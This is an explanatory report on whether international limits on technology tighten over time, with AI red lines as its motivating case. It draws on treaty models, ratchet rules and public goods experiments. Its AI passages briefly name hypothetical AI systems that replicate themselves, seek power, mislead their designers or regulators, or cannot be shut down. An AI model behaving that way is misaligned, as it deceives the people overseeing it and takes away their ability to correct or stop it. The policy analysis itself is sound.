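# Whether agreed limits on technology tighten over time or hold conduct at their first level

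## The question and the terms needed to answer it

When governments agree to limit a technology, the first limit is usually weak. Governments later made some first limits far stricter, left some unchanged, and relaxed or abandoned others. This history matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because scientists and campaigners are now asking governments to agree on international red lines. A red line is an agreed prohibition on a specified AI behaviour or use, whatever its benefits. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines, which forbid certain risks as intolerable instead of trying to manage them as ordinary regulation would.

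Critics object that a clear limit makes everything short of it look acceptable, and so holds conduct at a low standard. Proponents answer that the first limit can be tightened later. Both claims concern what happens after a limit is adopted, and most of the evidence comes from older technologies.

### What the proponents want

In March 2024 the Safe AI Forum, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, and the Beijing Academy of AI brought leading AI scientists to Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, attended, as *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) records. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five prohibitions:

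- No AI system should be capable of replicating or upgrading itself unless humans have expressly approved the step and take part in it.
- No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
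- No system should be able consistently to mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood of crossing the other lines, or its capability to do so.

The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and undertook to build on it at later meetings as the technology developed.

Eighteen months later, the appeal had spread from scientists to a wider public. On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, a coalition of civil society groups launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), urges governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have since signed the call. The organisers endorse no particular line, but their examples include bans on delegating nuclear launch authority to AI and on building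 systems that nobody can shut down immediately if human control fails.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, separates red lines against unacceptable uses of AI from red lines against unacceptable behaviours by AI systems. A ban on using AI to impersonate someone restrains the user, while a rule that a system must never claim to be human, even when instructed to, restrains the developer, who would have to demonstrate compliance before release.

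### The objection and the reply

In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models for fully autonomous weapons. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, grants that the refusal may have ethical value but worries about the impression it leaves about weapons that remain permitted. Armed forces already use AI systems that generate profiles of targets and pass them to a human for approval. She argues that this person often lacks the context needed to judge whether the target is lawful, so the approval protects civilians very little while making the arrangement look legitimate. Anthropic had also refused to allow mass domestic surveillance, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* drew a similar inference, asking whether the company thought mass surveillance of non-Americans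 was fine.

Tucker (2025), in *To Have Democracy, We Must Contest Data*, criticises the Global Call itself. She argues that red lines for "AI" do not address the mass collection of data on which the companies' power rests, and that AI governance laws may entrench and legitimise dependence on the companies' products. Gizmodo was harsher in *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*, saying that the experts had given up on a clear path for AI and settled for extreme cases that everybody already thinks are bad.

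So far the exchange consists of arguments, and nobody in it has measured anything. Villar reasons from the law of war and from the way targeting systems handle data, but she does not test whether anyone came to think better of human-approved targeting because Anthropic had ruled out the autonomous kind. The objection also combines two mechanisms that could operate separately. One is legitimation, in which the public stops objecting to whatever the limit permits. The other is anchoring, in which a first number or rule pulls negotiators' later judgments and offers towards itself. If a treaty defined a "serious" loss from an autonomous cyberattack as $100 million, delegates ten years later might haggle over $80 million or $90 million, although none of them would have proposed more than $5 million if they had started afresh.

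Proponents rarely dispute that the first red lines will set a low standard. The organisers of the Global Call describe red lines as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree, and see this as an advantage because it makes agreement feasible. Global Partners Digital (2026), a human rights organisation, wants enforceable red lines as the "minimum common denominator for accountability". The OECD-hosted post describes a minimum baseline and groundwork for later cooperation on technical standards, incident reporting and emergencies. So the two sides largely agree about the starting point but disagree about what it leads to.

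The proponents expect limits to tighten over time but have not yet proposed much of a mechanism for it. The Global Call's organisers would build a treaty on a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent body to oversee implementation. They do not include a procedure for making the list stricter, though one might be added, and many treaties have one. Whether a limit tightens may depend a good deal on such procedures, so a campaign that relies on later tightening has reason to specify them at the outset.

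### Which way is stricter

Tightening means making a limit stricter. Loosening means making it less strict, including through delays, exemptions, non-enforcement and withdrawal as well as weaker numbers. "Raise" and "lower" are ambiguous here, because lowering a cap tightens it while lowering a floor loosens it.

| Kind of limit | Invented example | Tightening | Loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on a harm | At most 100 grams of a pollutant per kilometre | The cap falls to 80 | The cap rises to 120 |
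| Floor for safety | At least 100 hours of testing before release | The floor rises to 150 | The floor falls to 50 |
| Prohibition | No AI system may authorise a nuclear launch | The ban extends to related command decisions | The ban gains an exemption for emergencies |

David Manheim, writing on the forum LessWrong, retold an old joke about a reservoir with a sign forbidding anyone to drink below a certain line. When the water sinks that far, the managers move the sign down five feet and call it "restructuring the baseline". The sign sets a floor, so moving it down loosens the limit. Manheim complained that AI red lines have loosened in the same way, and that each line drawn and then ignored weakens the next. Another participant replied, under the post *Smokey, this is not Nam, or already over the red line*, that past failures show only that people must do more to define lines and agree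 on them. Both agreed that lines need enforcement.

Calling a limit "tighter" does not mean it is better. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found that participants were divided on red lines, and one warned that lines set too early could handicap beneficial development. If he is right about a given line, loosening it would correct a mistake.

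A prohibition can change in effect while its wording stays the same, although the World Economic Forum (2025) lists consistent application across times and places among the desirable properties of a red line. The IDAIS lines are full of thresholds that need interpretation, such as power that grows "unduly", help that is "substantial" and losses that are "serious". The OECD-hosted post proposes a way to settle these thresholds. Experts and regulators first identify conduct that is clearly acceptable and conduct that is clearly not, then work through cases to shrink the grey area between them. This makes a line more precise, but it makes the line strict only if most of the doubtful cases are forbidden, and nothing in the method ensures that.

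### Three things that can move

People who say that a limit "moved" may mean a change in the legal text, in actual conduct, or in the gap between the limit and what technology allows. These three can diverge widely.

Suppose factories emit 120 units of some pollutant for each product they make. Governments agree on a cap of 100, which is about the lowest level factories can reach at reasonable cost. The factories comply, and emissions fall to 100. Some years later, an invention lets them reach 60 cheaply, but the governments leave the cap at 100.

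The text has not changed since adoption, so in legal terms the limit has never tightened. Conduct may still have improved. If the new process also saves fuel, factories will install it for their own reasons and emissions will drop to 60, half their starting level. The cap then no longer binds, so governments could repeal it without changing what any factory does. The gap between the limit and what technology allows has grown from zero to 40 units, so the unchanged cap is now lax compared with what factories could easily do.

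In a less happy version, the new process is cheap but saves no money. Factories may then stay at 100, because the law requires no more and customers regard a compliant product as clean. The cap still has some effect, since emissions might drift back to 120 without it, but factories forgo 40 units of easy improvement, as the critics of red lines predict. The text and the gap are identical in both versions, so only a record of conduct can distinguish them.

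The gap is unusually important for AI because the technology changes so fast. When the Department of Defense sought the right to "all lawful use" of AI models, the Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) called lawfulness a floor that would look increasingly shaky as capabilities advance. This can happen even if the law stays the same. Precise wording does not solve the problem. One participant in the interview study observed that the more concrete a red line becomes, the further it separates from the abstract danger that prompted it. If the line is set at a particular test score or amount of computing power, the danger can still arise without any model reaching it.

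### Two problems with the evidence

Nobody observes what would have happened without the limit. In the example, emissions fell by half, but this doesn't show that the cap caused the whole reduction. Without the cap, the invention might have come anyway, or it might have come later if the cap prompted engineers to work on the problem. A stricter cap might also have come sooner without the weak one, which may have satisfied the public and led campaigners to stop.

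The critics' claim depends on that last possibility, and comparing two ten-year histories, without the invention, shows how much they have to establish. In the first, governments adopt the cap of 100 at once and keep it, so emissions total 1,000 per yearly unit of output. In the second, they adopt nothing for *t* years, while emissions stay at 120, and then adopt a cap of 70. The total is 120*t* + 70(10 − *t*), or 700 + 50*t*, which equals 1,000 when *t* is 6. If the weak cap prevented a strict one that was less than six years away, it did harm. If the strict cap would have come later than that, or never, the weak cap was worth having. Historians can document the first history but have to estimate the second from other evidence, and people who disagree about red lines mostly disagree about *t*. The Global Call's organisers hold that waiting leaves less room, technically and politically, for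 effective action. They also fear irreversible harms, for which adding up yearly totals is the wrong measure, because a strict rule in year five can't prevent a catastrophe in year three.

Scholars write more about regimes that achieved something, which creates a different distortion. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, has attracted far more attention than agreements that changed little. If 10 of 40 agreements later tightened, and researchers studied 9 of those 10 but only 6 of the other 30, the literature would show a tightening rate of 60 per cent (9 of 15) when the true rate was 25 per cent.

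The Global Call's organisers select precedents in this way when they argue that red lines are possible. Their examples include the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, the Mine Ban Treaty and the Montreal Protocol. This is fair enough for their purpose, since a single success proves that success is possible. But such a selection does not show how often first limits grow stricter, which depends as much on obscure agreements as on celebrated ones.

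### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Laboratory experiments come closest to supplying the missing comparison. An experimenter can randomly assign some groups a weak first limit and others none, then observe both. But these experiments lack realism, because a session lasts an hour or two, the stakes are small, and the players are rarely diplomats.

Researchers use formal models to work out what follows from stated assumptions about what each party wants and knows. These models can show that an effect is possible and under what conditions, but not how common it is. A model described in Fast Company Middle East has a general-purpose AI developer and a second firm that adapts the developer's model for a particular market, each choosing how much to invest in safety and performance. A weak safety floor imposed only on the second firm can make the product less safe than it would be with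 no rule. A floor is weak if it is no higher than the level the firms would have reached unregulated. This outcome is worse than the stagnation that critics of red lines usually fear. But the researchers say the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

Legal texts show what the limit was, when it changed and whom it bound, but not whether anyone obeyed it. Case histories can show who pressed for a change, what burdens it imposed and whether the first number influenced later bargaining, but each covers only one case, usually a famous one. Comparing treaties with different rules for making changes helps isolate the effect of the rules, but governments chose those rules themselves, perhaps already knowing how much change they would tolerate. Dating events, such as a shipwreck and the stricter code that followed, establishes their order but not whether the code would have come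 anyway.

Statistical studies are the best way to avoid giving famous cases too much weight, because they can count the countries where limits did not tighten. They are less able to show what causes tightening. A country that adopts a strict rule early tends to differ in wealth and politics from one that does not, and those differences may explain why its rules kept getting stricter.

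## Formal models of starting with weak commitments and strengthening them

Governments that want a strict limit but cannot get every state to accept one can start small in two ways. They can sign a weak agreement with nearly everyone and strengthen it later, or a few keen states can sign a strict agreement and let others join when they are ready. Reluctant states in a broad, weak agreement are members from the outset and vote on every proposal to tighten it, whereas they join a narrow, strict one after the keen states have set the terms. The organisers of the Global Call have in effect chosen the broad route by settling for the lowest common denominator.

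### Depth against breadth

The breadth of an agreement is the number of parties it binds. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define its depth in practice as how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. A treaty that demands a 30 per cent cut in emissions is shallow if its members would have cut 28 per cent anyway. Depth and breadth tend to conflict because each extra party is likely to be less willing than those already in, so attracting it requires weaker terms. Downs and colleagues observed that many deep regimes have few members, while large regimes tend to be shallow. They asked whether states must sometimes choose between tackling a problem aggressively and building a community of states, and said they did not know.

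Two years later, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) proposed a way to soften the conflict in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*. They note that most international organisations start small and grow, and argue that founders can gain by admitting members in order of preference. The result is a structure-induced equilibrium, a stable outcome that depends on the rules and the order of events as well as on what the members want.

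This process can be illustrated with ten imaginary states, numbered 1 to 10 by the depth of agreement each prefers. State 1 is the least willing and state 10 the keenest, and each likes an agreement better the closer its depth is to the state's own number. Depth starts at 0, meaning no agreement, and members vote to change it one level at a time. In one version, all ten states begin together. In the other, states 8, 9 and 10 begin alone and then admit the rest one at a time, from state 7 down to state 1. Members can vote again after each admission.

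| Votes needed to change the depth | Final depth if all ten begin together | Final depth if states 8, 9 and 10 begin and the rest join in order |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 5 | 6 |
| Two-thirds | 4 | 7 |
| Three-quarters | 3 | 8 |
| All members | 1 | 8 |

Under the two-thirds rule, when all ten states begin together, each increase needs seven votes. Seven states want a depth of at least 4 but only six want 5, so the agreement stops at 4. When states 8, 9 and 10 begin alone, two of the three want a depth of 9, and they adopt it. States 7 and 6 join without changing the depth, because too few members want less. When state 5 joins, four of the six members prefer 8 to 9, and the depth drops to 8. It drops again, to 7, when state 2 joins. State 1 then makes no difference, since a further cut needs seven votes and only six states want it.

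If a simple majority can change how strict a treaty's limits are, the order in which members join hardly matters. The order matters more when the limits are harder to change, because a more demanding rule protects what members have already agreed. A consensus rule, under which any party can block a change by objecting, holds both weak and strict treaties at their first level. Campaigners who start with many members and weak limits therefore need a procedure that makes change easy, while those who start with few members and strict limits may prefer one that makes it difficult.

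The example assumes that every outsider eventually joins, which is a strong assumption for state 1 when the depth is 8. Suppose instead that a state joins only if the current depth is closer to its preference than no agreement would be. At a depth of 8, states 7, 6 and 5 still join, state 4 is indifferent, and states 3, 2 and 1 stay out. The founders could attract them by making membership valuable, perhaps by offering access to a market. Otherwise the trade-off returns, because greater depth means fewer members. Six states that cut a pollutant sharply may achieve more than ten that barely cut it, but if one outsider could cause a catastrophe alone, the states that stay out may matter most.

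Downs and colleagues tested their argument against the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. The European history fits the argument, since six states founded the European Economic Community in 1957, Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, and integration deepened as membership grew. But this is one case, and growing trade between the members might have produced the same pattern. Twenty environmental agreements are also too few to settle the question, because founders choose how to begin. They may start with a small group when a problem concerns a few willing neighbours, who would have reached a deep agreement regardless of the order in which states joined.

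### Small steps that nobody can take back

In the example, a broad agreement never tightens after its first round of voting because no state changes its mind. A weak treaty can therefore deepen only if something, such as trust, changes what its members are willing to do. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in 1960 that people who contribute in stages can make each contribution depend on what others have given, according to Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007), who tested the idea in a laboratory.

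Suppose two states agree to destroy 100 missiles each. If they do this all at once, a state that cheats gains an advantage of 100 missiles. If they destroy five at a time, and each stops when the other stops, neither can get more than five ahead. But no further cuts depend on the final five, so neither state has a reason to destroy them. Each can foresee this, so neither has a reason to honour the step before, and the same reasoning may undo every earlier step.

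Marx and Matthews (2000), in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, model people who fund a shared project over several rounds and see only the total raised so far. When there is a fixed last round, contributing in stages can achieve more than a single round could, provided that completing the project brings a sudden jump in benefits. Someone who gains 10 from completion will pay the last 5 out of self-interest, which gives the others a reason to make the earlier payments. Eradicating a disease brings such a jump because vaccination can then stop, but most caps on pollution do not. If there is no last round, very patient players can come close to the best outcome even without a jump.

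Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, model two players who each choose a level of cooperation in every period and can raise or hold that level but never lower it. Cooperating makes a player worse off and the other better off. Since neither can retaliate by cooperating less, the only punishment is to withhold future increases, so there must always be a future increase left to withhold. Cooperation therefore starts low and rises in every period toward a limit it never reaches.

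In one of their numerical examples, a player's payoff in each period is the other player's level minus half the square of its own. Both do best at a level of 1, where each receives 0.5 per period. If players value each period at 80 per cent of the one before, the best path they can sustain follows the rule

*c*ₜ₊₁ = 0.4 + 0.625 *c*ₜ²

which gives levels of 0.4, 0.5, 0.556, 0.593 and so on towards 0.8. The opening step of 0.4 is as large as it can be. A player who refused to take it, while the other went to 0.4 and stopped there, would receive 0.4 in every period. A player who follows the path receives 0.32 at first and nearly 0.48 eventually, which is worth exactly the same once the later payoffs are discounted. Any larger first step would make cheating pay.

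The path stops short of 1 because the last increases in cooperation add very little to payoffs. If both players moved from 0.99 to 1, each would gain 0.00005 per period, whereas a player who skipped the step would save about 0.01. The shortfall lowers payoffs only slightly in this example, since a level of 0.8 yields 96 per cent of the maximum, and it shrinks as players become more patient. With a different payoff function, in which the gains from cooperation rise in a straight line up to a ceiling, patient players approach full cooperation, but players below a certain level of patience never begin to cooperate.

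A ratchet rule, under which a commitment may rise or stay level but may not fall, can limit cooperation. In Lockwood and Thomas's model, sufficiently patient players could cooperate fully from the first period if their commitments were reversible, because each could punish cheating by reverting to its old conduct. When commitments are irreversible, a weak start is the best they can do, even though both would prefer full cooperation. A low first limit is therefore not necessarily evidence of bad faith. The model fits physical commitments better than legal ones. Lockwood and Thomas mention dismantled weapons and costly pollution controls, which are hard to reverse. A state can leave a treaty that contains a ratchet rule and can then punish cheating by reverting to its old conduct.

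In a trade model by Chisik (1998), liberalisation starts slowly for a related reason. Firms that expect lower tariffs specialise and build capacity for a particular trading partner, which raises the cost of a later breakdown. Each round of liberalisation therefore makes a lower tariff self-enforcing in the next.

Ignorance of what is feasible may deter governments from strong commitments as much as mistrust does. Sabel and Victor (2016), in *Making the Paris Process More Effective*, argue that cautious governments would sooner accept deadlock on climate policy than commit themselves to cuts that may prove too costly. They propose provisional goals, local experiments and regular comparison of the results. On this view, governments learn what is feasible from a weak first limit, and Sabel and Victor expect them to relax some goals as well as tighten others.

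### When good performance is punished

All of this assumes that doing well today brings some reward tomorrow. Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) analyses an enterprise for which doing well also brings harder targets. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* describes the classic setting, Soviet planning, in which planners raised the target of a factory that met or exceeded its plan, so the manager had less reason to make an effort. Economists call the manager's response the ratchet effect, but this report calls it "holding back" to avoid confusion with the ratchet rule.

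Suppose a manager earns a bonus of 1 rouble for each unit above target, and one extra unit this year raises the target by 0.3 units in each later year. If the manager will stay in the job for five more years after this one, making the extra unit gains 1 rouble now and loses 1.5 roubles later, so the factory produces less than it could. With only three more years, the later loss is 0.9 roubles and the extra unit is worth making.

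A firm under a pollution cap faces the same choice if the regulator bases the next cap on what firms have achieved. A plant that could cut its emissions from 100 units to 70 may stay at 100 so that the regulator doesn't learn that a stricter cap is feasible. The cap then stays where it is, although nobody has opposed tightening it. States can also hold back if a treaty ties their later obligations to their present results.

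A party has reason to hold back if performing well now would increase its own burden later. A schedule of stricter caps fixed in advance removes that reason, because the caps tighten whatever the firm reveals, but the regulator may choose them badly because it lacks information. Competition may also remove the reason to hold back. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports laboratory experiments in which holding back was substantial without competition and almost absent with it. But those experiments concerned employers and workers, and rival firms that face one regulator might agree to reveal nothing.

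### Why a first limit might stick, and who might want to move it

Investment can lock a weak limit in place. Suppose the factories in the earlier example emit 120 units of a pollutant, and society values each unit removed at 2 million dollars. A filter that brings emissions down to 100 costs 30 million, and a new process that brings them down to 70 costs 80 million. Going straight to the new process removes 50 units, worth 100 million, for a net gain of 20 million. But if a cap of 100 has already led the factories to buy filters, the new process removes only 30 more units, worth 60 million, at the same cost of 80 million. A sensible government would then leave the cap at 100, although the stricter limit was the better choice at the start.

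This kind of lock-in lasts only until the filters need replacing. The factories must then spend 30 million just to stay at 100, so the new process costs only 50 million extra and its benefits again exceed its cost. Lock-in depends largely on whether the first investment helps with the next step. The capacity in Chisik's model becomes more useful as trade grows freer, whereas the new process makes the filters useless.

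Two other forces are political. Public attention may fade after governments announce an agreement, which makes it harder for campaigners to raise money and gives ministers less credit for a second round. The least willing party also keeps any veto it had at the start. Its position may even be stronger, because refusing at the start might have left everyone without an agreement, while refusing later preserves one it can accept. Sabel and Victor would make the status quo uncomfortable for parties that obstruct by using a "penalty default", a severe sanction such as exclusion from a valuable market.

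Firms can also push for tighter limits. A company that already emits only 70 units loses nothing if the cap falls from 100 to 70, but its rivals must buy new equipment, so it may lobby for the stricter cap. DuPont, which made both ozone-depleting chemicals and substitutes for them, is a familiar example. A company emitting 70 units has no reason to want a cap of 50, however, if it would have to invest as well. The chance to disadvantage rivals also gives a firm a reason to reveal a cleaner process if they would struggle to match it, but it gains by hiding the process if they could copy it cheaply.

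### Whether good compliance is good news

Proponents of a weak first limit often point out that states mostly keep their promises, so a modest treaty can establish a habit of compliance on which later rules can build. Scholars whom Downs and colleagues call the managerial school had found that states generally complied with treaties and that enforcement had little to do with it. They blamed violations on ambiguous wording, lack of capacity or uncontrollable social and economic change, and recommended helping states rather than punishing them.

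Downs and colleagues accept that states generally comply with treaties without much enforcement, but they dispute the conclusion that enforcement is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 per cent. Both districts' orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that an orchestra short of practice will choose easier music. States also choose which treaties to sign, and if they sign only easy ones, they will comply without much enforcement. Their compliance is then little evidence of how they would behave under a demanding treaty.

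In one trade model, two countries begin with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to reduce them, and each can punish cheating by abandoning the agreement for a time. A threat to abandon it for two periods is enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits, and even the threat of permanent breakdown supports a cut of no more than about 37 per cent.

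Historical evidence suggests that stricter rules and stronger enforcement go together. The second strategic arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, SALT II, left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, so it was not very hard to comply with. In world trade and European integration, where rules became stricter over time, enforcement also grew stronger. Limits on oil discharges from tankers at sea had little success between 1954 and 1978, but compliance became almost perfect after regulators required special ballast tanks and could detain a ship that lacked them, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day.

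That contrast does not isolate the effect of enforcement, because an inspector can also see a missing tank far more easily than an illegal discharge at sea. The paper concedes that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. If an invention makes a strict limit cheap to meet, states may obey it without any threat. High compliance with a weak limit is thus poor evidence of whether a strict one would work.

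### Predictions that evidence could test

These models disagree about what the record of a limit should look like:

- If voting rules matter as much as the ten-state example implies, broad treaties under a consensus rule should rarely tighten unless their members' interests change. Treaties founded by a few keen states should keep most of their depth as they grow.
- Gradual cooperation under a ratchet rule should produce frequent steps that become smaller, and the steps should stop when one party fails to take its turn. Lock-in through investment predicts long flat stretches followed by jumps when equipment wears out.
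- Holding back should leave firms bunched just inside the limit wherever regulators set the next limit by observed performance. The bunching should be weaker under a schedule fixed in advance.
- Firms that are ahead of their rivals should lobby for limits at the level they have reached and resist anything stricter.
- Tightening should bring either more violations or stronger enforcement, if Downs and colleagues are right. A limit that tightened repeatedly with neither would count against them, unless compliance had become cheaper in the meantime.

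None of these models includes anchoring, because the players' preferences do not depend on the first number they hear. If two groups with identical interests had different first limits, and each then negotiated a new limit with no existing rule in force, the models would give no reason to expect different agreements. Under anchoring, the group with the weaker first limit should agree to a weaker new one.

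## Laboratory experiments on first offers, minimum levels and ratchet rules

Formal models leave anchoring out, so evidence for it has to come from observing people. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman first demonstrated it in 1974, and Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler applied the idea to first offers in negotiation in 2001. A first offer lapses if talks over a price fail, whereas an existing treaty limit stays in force if talks on tightening it fail. Delegates may therefore settle near the old limit because the least willing party can fall back on it, and not because the number has influenced anyone's judgment.

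The old limit may also act as a focal point, a solution that parties converge on because each expects the others to choose it. Suppose two delegates would each accept any cap between 50 and 100 units, but both lose heavily if they fail to agree by midnight. If the old cap was 80, each may propose 80 because the other probably will. Unlike an anchor, a focal point influences a delegate only if she thinks the other delegate has the same number in mind. A public recommendation of 60 from a respected scientific panel could therefore quickly replace 80 as the focal point, even if neither delegate had changed her view of what is reasonable.

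An experiment could separate the effects of anchors and focal points. Negotiators with identical payoffs would first live under a cap of 80 or 60, assigned at random. The cap would then expire, so that nobody could fall back on it. Each negotiator would next bargain with someone who had lived under the other cap, and both would know this, so they would share no obvious number. If those who had started at 80 still argued for weaker caps than those who had started at 60, anchoring would be the likely reason. The main experiments on ratchet rules test what people do when today's contribution sets a minimum for tomorrow's, and do not separate anchors from focal points.

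### What a ratchet rule does in a public goods game

In a public goods game, each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to keep and how much to put into a common fund that benefits everyone. In a version run by the University of Cologne, four people each receive 100 tokens per round, and every token in the fund pays half a token to each of them. A contributor therefore gets back half of what she gives, while the group as a whole gets back double. If all four give everything, each ends the round with 200 tokens instead of 100. But if one gives nothing while the other three give everything, she ends with 250 and they end with 150 each. States that could cut their emissions face a similar temptation to leave the cuts to others.

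Gallier and Sturm (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, ran a related game at the University of Magdeburg with 340 participants in 85 groups of four. Each group played five separate games of five rounds. Some groups had no ratchet rule, some had a weak rule under which nobody could give less than in the previous round, and some had a strict rule under which everybody had to give more. The minimum went back to zero at the start of each new game. A selfish player would have given about 15 of 100 tokens per round, and without the strict rule a group did best if everyone gave 90. Gallier and Sturm therefore measured cooperation on a scale where 15 tokens count as 0 per cent and 90 tokens as 100 per cent.

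*More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not* (Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm, 2024) reports an experiment in which 368 participants played the Cologne game online for five rounds. About half the groups made one decision per round, and the rest made five, adding to their contribution in steps. Within each arrangement, some groups had a weak ratchet rule and some had none. A selfish player gives nothing and the ideal contribution is 100 tokens, so a contribution in tokens is also a percentage of the ideal.

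| Experiment | Ratchet rule | First round | Last round | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magdeburg, one decision per round | None | 49.4 | 28.7 | 39.8 |
| Magdeburg, one decision per round | Weak | 11.3 | 32.3 | 22.3 |
| Magdeburg, one decision per round | Strict | 10.1 | 30.3 | 20.3 |
| Cologne, one decision per round | None | 46.4 | 11.1 | 31.5 |
| Cologne, one decision per round | Weak | 20.9 | 35.6 | 28.7 |
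| Cologne, five decisions per round | None | 67.8 | 52.1 | 59.5 |
| Cologne, five decisions per round | Weak | 47.1 | 68.1 | 58.4 |

In Magdeburg, both ratchet rules almost halved average cooperation. In Cologne, the rule had no statistically significant effect on it. In both places, cooperation started high and declined in groups without a ratchet rule, while it started low and rose in groups with one.

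The comparison groups show that people in the Magdeburg experiment would have contributed more without the weak rule. Yet cooperation nearly tripled over a typical game in the groups that had the rule, so someone who saw only those groups might well have credited it. A treaty whose limits grow stricter at every review could likewise produce less restraint than there would have been without it, and nobody could tell from the treaty's record alone.

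### Why people start low

If all players were selfish, the weak rule would change nothing, because they would give 15 tokens in every round anyway. But many people are willing to contribute as long as others do, and they protect themselves by giving less when others take advantage of them. A ratchet rule removes that protection, because a generous first contribution commits them to being generous for the rest of the game.

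This is a form of holding back, but the motive differs from that of the Soviet factory manager, who hid what his factory could do. The Magdeburg participants knew they all had the same payoffs, so they had nothing to hide, but they could avoid leaving themselves exposed. Their behaviour looks more like the path in Lockwood and Thomas's model, where cooperation has to start low because nobody can punish a cheat by cutting back.

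Most of the caution appeared before any participant had been let down by their group. In the opening round of the first game, cooperation was 21.7 per cent under the weak rule and 57.4 per cent without a rule. Bad experiences then added to the caution. Under the weak rule, participants who had given more than the rest of their group in one game cooperated 7.3 percentage points less in the next game than those who had not. The difference was 9 points under the strict rule and less than 1 point without a rule. Gallier and Sturm did not assign these experiences at random, and unusually generous people might drift back towards the average anyway, but that drift should also have appeared in the groups without a rule, where there was almost none.

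People did not learn to use the strict rule better with practice. Average cooperation under it fell from 35 per cent in the first game to 10.4 per cent in the fifth. Without a rule, cooperation fell less, from 46.6 to 34.2 per cent.

The Cologne experiment helps explain why the rule did less damage there. Without the rule, a participant who had given more than the others cut her next contribution by about 17 tokens, while one who had given less raised hers by only about 6. This imbalance makes contributions decline over time. A ratchet rule blocks the cuts and keeps the increases, so it would help if people started at the same level as they would without it. Gallier and colleagues simulated groups in which half the players never contributed and half responded to what others gave. These groups did as well with the rule as without it when the second half opened at about 41 per cent of the level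 they would have chosen without it. The real participants opened at 45 per cent, and they did about as well with the rule as without it.

### Why smaller steps worked better

Gallier and Sturm describe two earlier experiments in which contributions were higher under a ratchet rule, which let participants raise their pledges but not lower them, than when participants could do both. In Dorsey (1992), participants could revise their pledges continuously until the period ended, and only the final pledge counted. In Kurzban and colleagues (2001), the difference was larger when participants saw only the lowest pledge in their group.

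In those experiments, a participant could raise her pledge slightly, wait for the others to follow, and then raise it again, so she was never far ahead of them. The rule also made each pledge credible, because nobody could raise a pledge to encourage others and then withdraw it at the last second. Each period began from zero, so a mistake did not carry over to the next. In Magdeburg, by contrast, participants had to choose a whole round's contribution at once and were bound by it for the rest of the game.

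The five-decision groups in Cologne fall between these cases. They contributed about 18 tokens at the first decision and smaller amounts later, reaching nearly 60 by the end of an average round, almost twice the average of the groups that decided once. Smaller steps also kept participants' contributions closer together. Measured by how far each participant was above or below the rest of the group, the middle half of participants spanned 35 tokens without a ratchet rule and about 6 with five decisions.

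These groups also had a ratchet, but only within each round, when participants could add to the fund but could not take anything back. People seem to have accepted irreversible commitments when these were small and when they could respond to the others almost at once. The formal ratchet rule, which extended the commitment from one round to the next, neither helped nor hurt overall.

### Whether a longer game would favour the rule

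Ratchet rules look much better in the last-round figures than in the averages. In Cologne, with one decision per round, participants under the rule ended at 35.6 tokens and those without it at 11.1. Over all five rounds, the groups with the rule were only 14 tokens per person behind. If everyone had repeated their last-round decisions in a sixth round, those groups would have moved ahead.

The Magdeburg figures are less encouraging. Groups under the weak rule finished the average game 87 percentage points behind in total, and they led by less than 4 points in the last round. They would have needed 25 more rounds to catch up if cooperation had stayed at its last-round level, or four more if both trends had continued in a straight line. If each round stood for one five-year cycle of climate pledges, catching up would take 125 years or 20 years.

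Neither extrapolation is reliable. Participants knew which round was the last, so those without a rule had no future cooperation to protect at the end and could stop giving. In a longer game, they might have kept contributing for more rounds, and participants with a rule might have started even more cautiously because a generous opening would have committed them for longer. An experimenter could test this by varying the number of rounds, or by ending the game at random so that nobody knew which round would be the last.

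A total also counts early and late contributions equally, but timing matters more for some problems than for others. Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022) object in *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect* that a ratchet rule shifts effort into later periods, whereas climate policy needs deep cuts soon.

### Binding and voluntary minimum levels

Alt and colleagues tested a possible remedy for the low start. Before each game, every member of a group proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal became everyone's minimum for the first round. The weak ratchet rule applied after that. The minimum was binding in some groups and only a suggestion in others.

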